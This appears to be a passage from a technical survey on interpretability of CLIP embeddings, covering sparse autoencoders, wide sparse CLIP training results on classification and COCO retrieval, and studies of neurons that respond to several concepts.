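SAEs can also learn two directions for one concept. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) finds that standard SAEs on CLIP tend to learn directions that are active only for images or only for text. In *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), a method for matching such directions more than doubled how often sparse codes ranked the right caption first for an image, but only to 16%. Finding more directions than dimensions therefore does not establish superposition, since some directions may be image and text versions of the same concept.

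Interpretability scores for directions have a similar weakness. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that a common score, based on embedding similarity, is inflated for encoders whose embeddings are concentrated in a few directions. If most images have similar embeddings, so will the images that activate any one direction. Dimensional collapse could therefore make an SAE seem more interpretable.

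Before applying an SAE to CLIP, researchers can test it on synthetic data whose concept directions are known. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) generated artificial image-text pairs with 20 active concepts each and similarity statistics like CLIP's, and checked that its SAE recovered the known directions. An SAE that fails this test should not be trusted on CLIP, but one that passes may still fail there, because CLIP's concepts may not add up in the same way even if the similarities match.

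### Training CLIP with wide, sparse embeddings

A model can also learn sparse embeddings during contrastive training, without a separate SAE. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) widened CLIP's embedding from 768 to 55,296 coordinates and added a ReLU after the final projection. They trained a large model twice on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, with a minimum temperature of 0.02 in one run and 0.025 in the other.

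| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse, τ ≥ 0.02 | Sparse, τ ≥ 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active coordinates | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Six general classification tests, average | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Six fine-grained tests, average | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

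*The general tests include ImageNet. The last two rows give the share of correct first results on COCO, a set of captioned photographs.*

Sparsity lowered performance slightly in classification but more in retrieval. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly encode the main subject of an image, while COCO captions often mention several subjects. This would be a form of feature suppression. The effect got worse at the higher temperature, as the loss of the small digit did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The classification gains may not come from sparsity, because the wider projection also increased the image encoder's parameter count by 14%.

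Smaller runs, with 15 million pairs, give rare evidence on how width and temperature affect an image-text model. Widening the embedding improved ImageNet accuracy only when the model also had the ReLU, so width did not seem to limit ordinary CLIP on this test at that scale. At the ordinary width, adding the ReLU lowered accuracy. A model with the ReLU may need more width because one coordinate can no longer represent opposite values with opposite signs.

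Raising the minimum temperature reduced the number of active coordinates, and accuracy fell substantially at a minimum of 0.05. Qin and colleagues have no full explanation, but the earlier theory suggests one. Non-negative embeddings cannot average to zero, so two unrelated examples reach the lowest possible similarity, zero, only if they share no active coordinates. A higher temperature spreads the repulsion over all mismatched pairs instead of only the hardest ones, which may favour using fewer coordinates per example. No experiment has tested this inference.

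Most of the sparse model's coordinates responded to both images and text, unlike the SAE directions described above. One coordinate responded to both dog roses and rose hips. These could be two overlapping concepts or, since rose hips are the fruit of roses, a single concept. Designed concepts would make the distinction clear, but these runs did not include any.

### Neurons that respond to several concepts

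Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for superposition inside CLIP's image encoder instead of in its output. They recorded 24,576 neurons while CLIP ViT-L/14 processed 500 images of simple shapes. Some neurons responded to several properties, including one that responded most strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then gave each pair of properties an overlap score and compared it with how often CLIP's embeddings lay closer to the average for the wrong property. Pairs with higher scores tended to have more errors, but the researchers call the correlation weak.

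The score also doesn't measure overlap well, because it adds each neuron's preferences for the two properties and then sums over neurons. A hundred neurons that respond equally to red and square get the same total as fifty that respond only to red and fifty that respond only to square. A high score may therefore mean only that many neurons respond to one property or the other.

Even a better score would be weak evidence about the embedding, because later layers can combine neurons that each respond to several properties into a separate direction for each property. The test also counts only errors in recognizing single properties, so it does not show that neuron overlap makes CLIP attach colours to the wrong objects.
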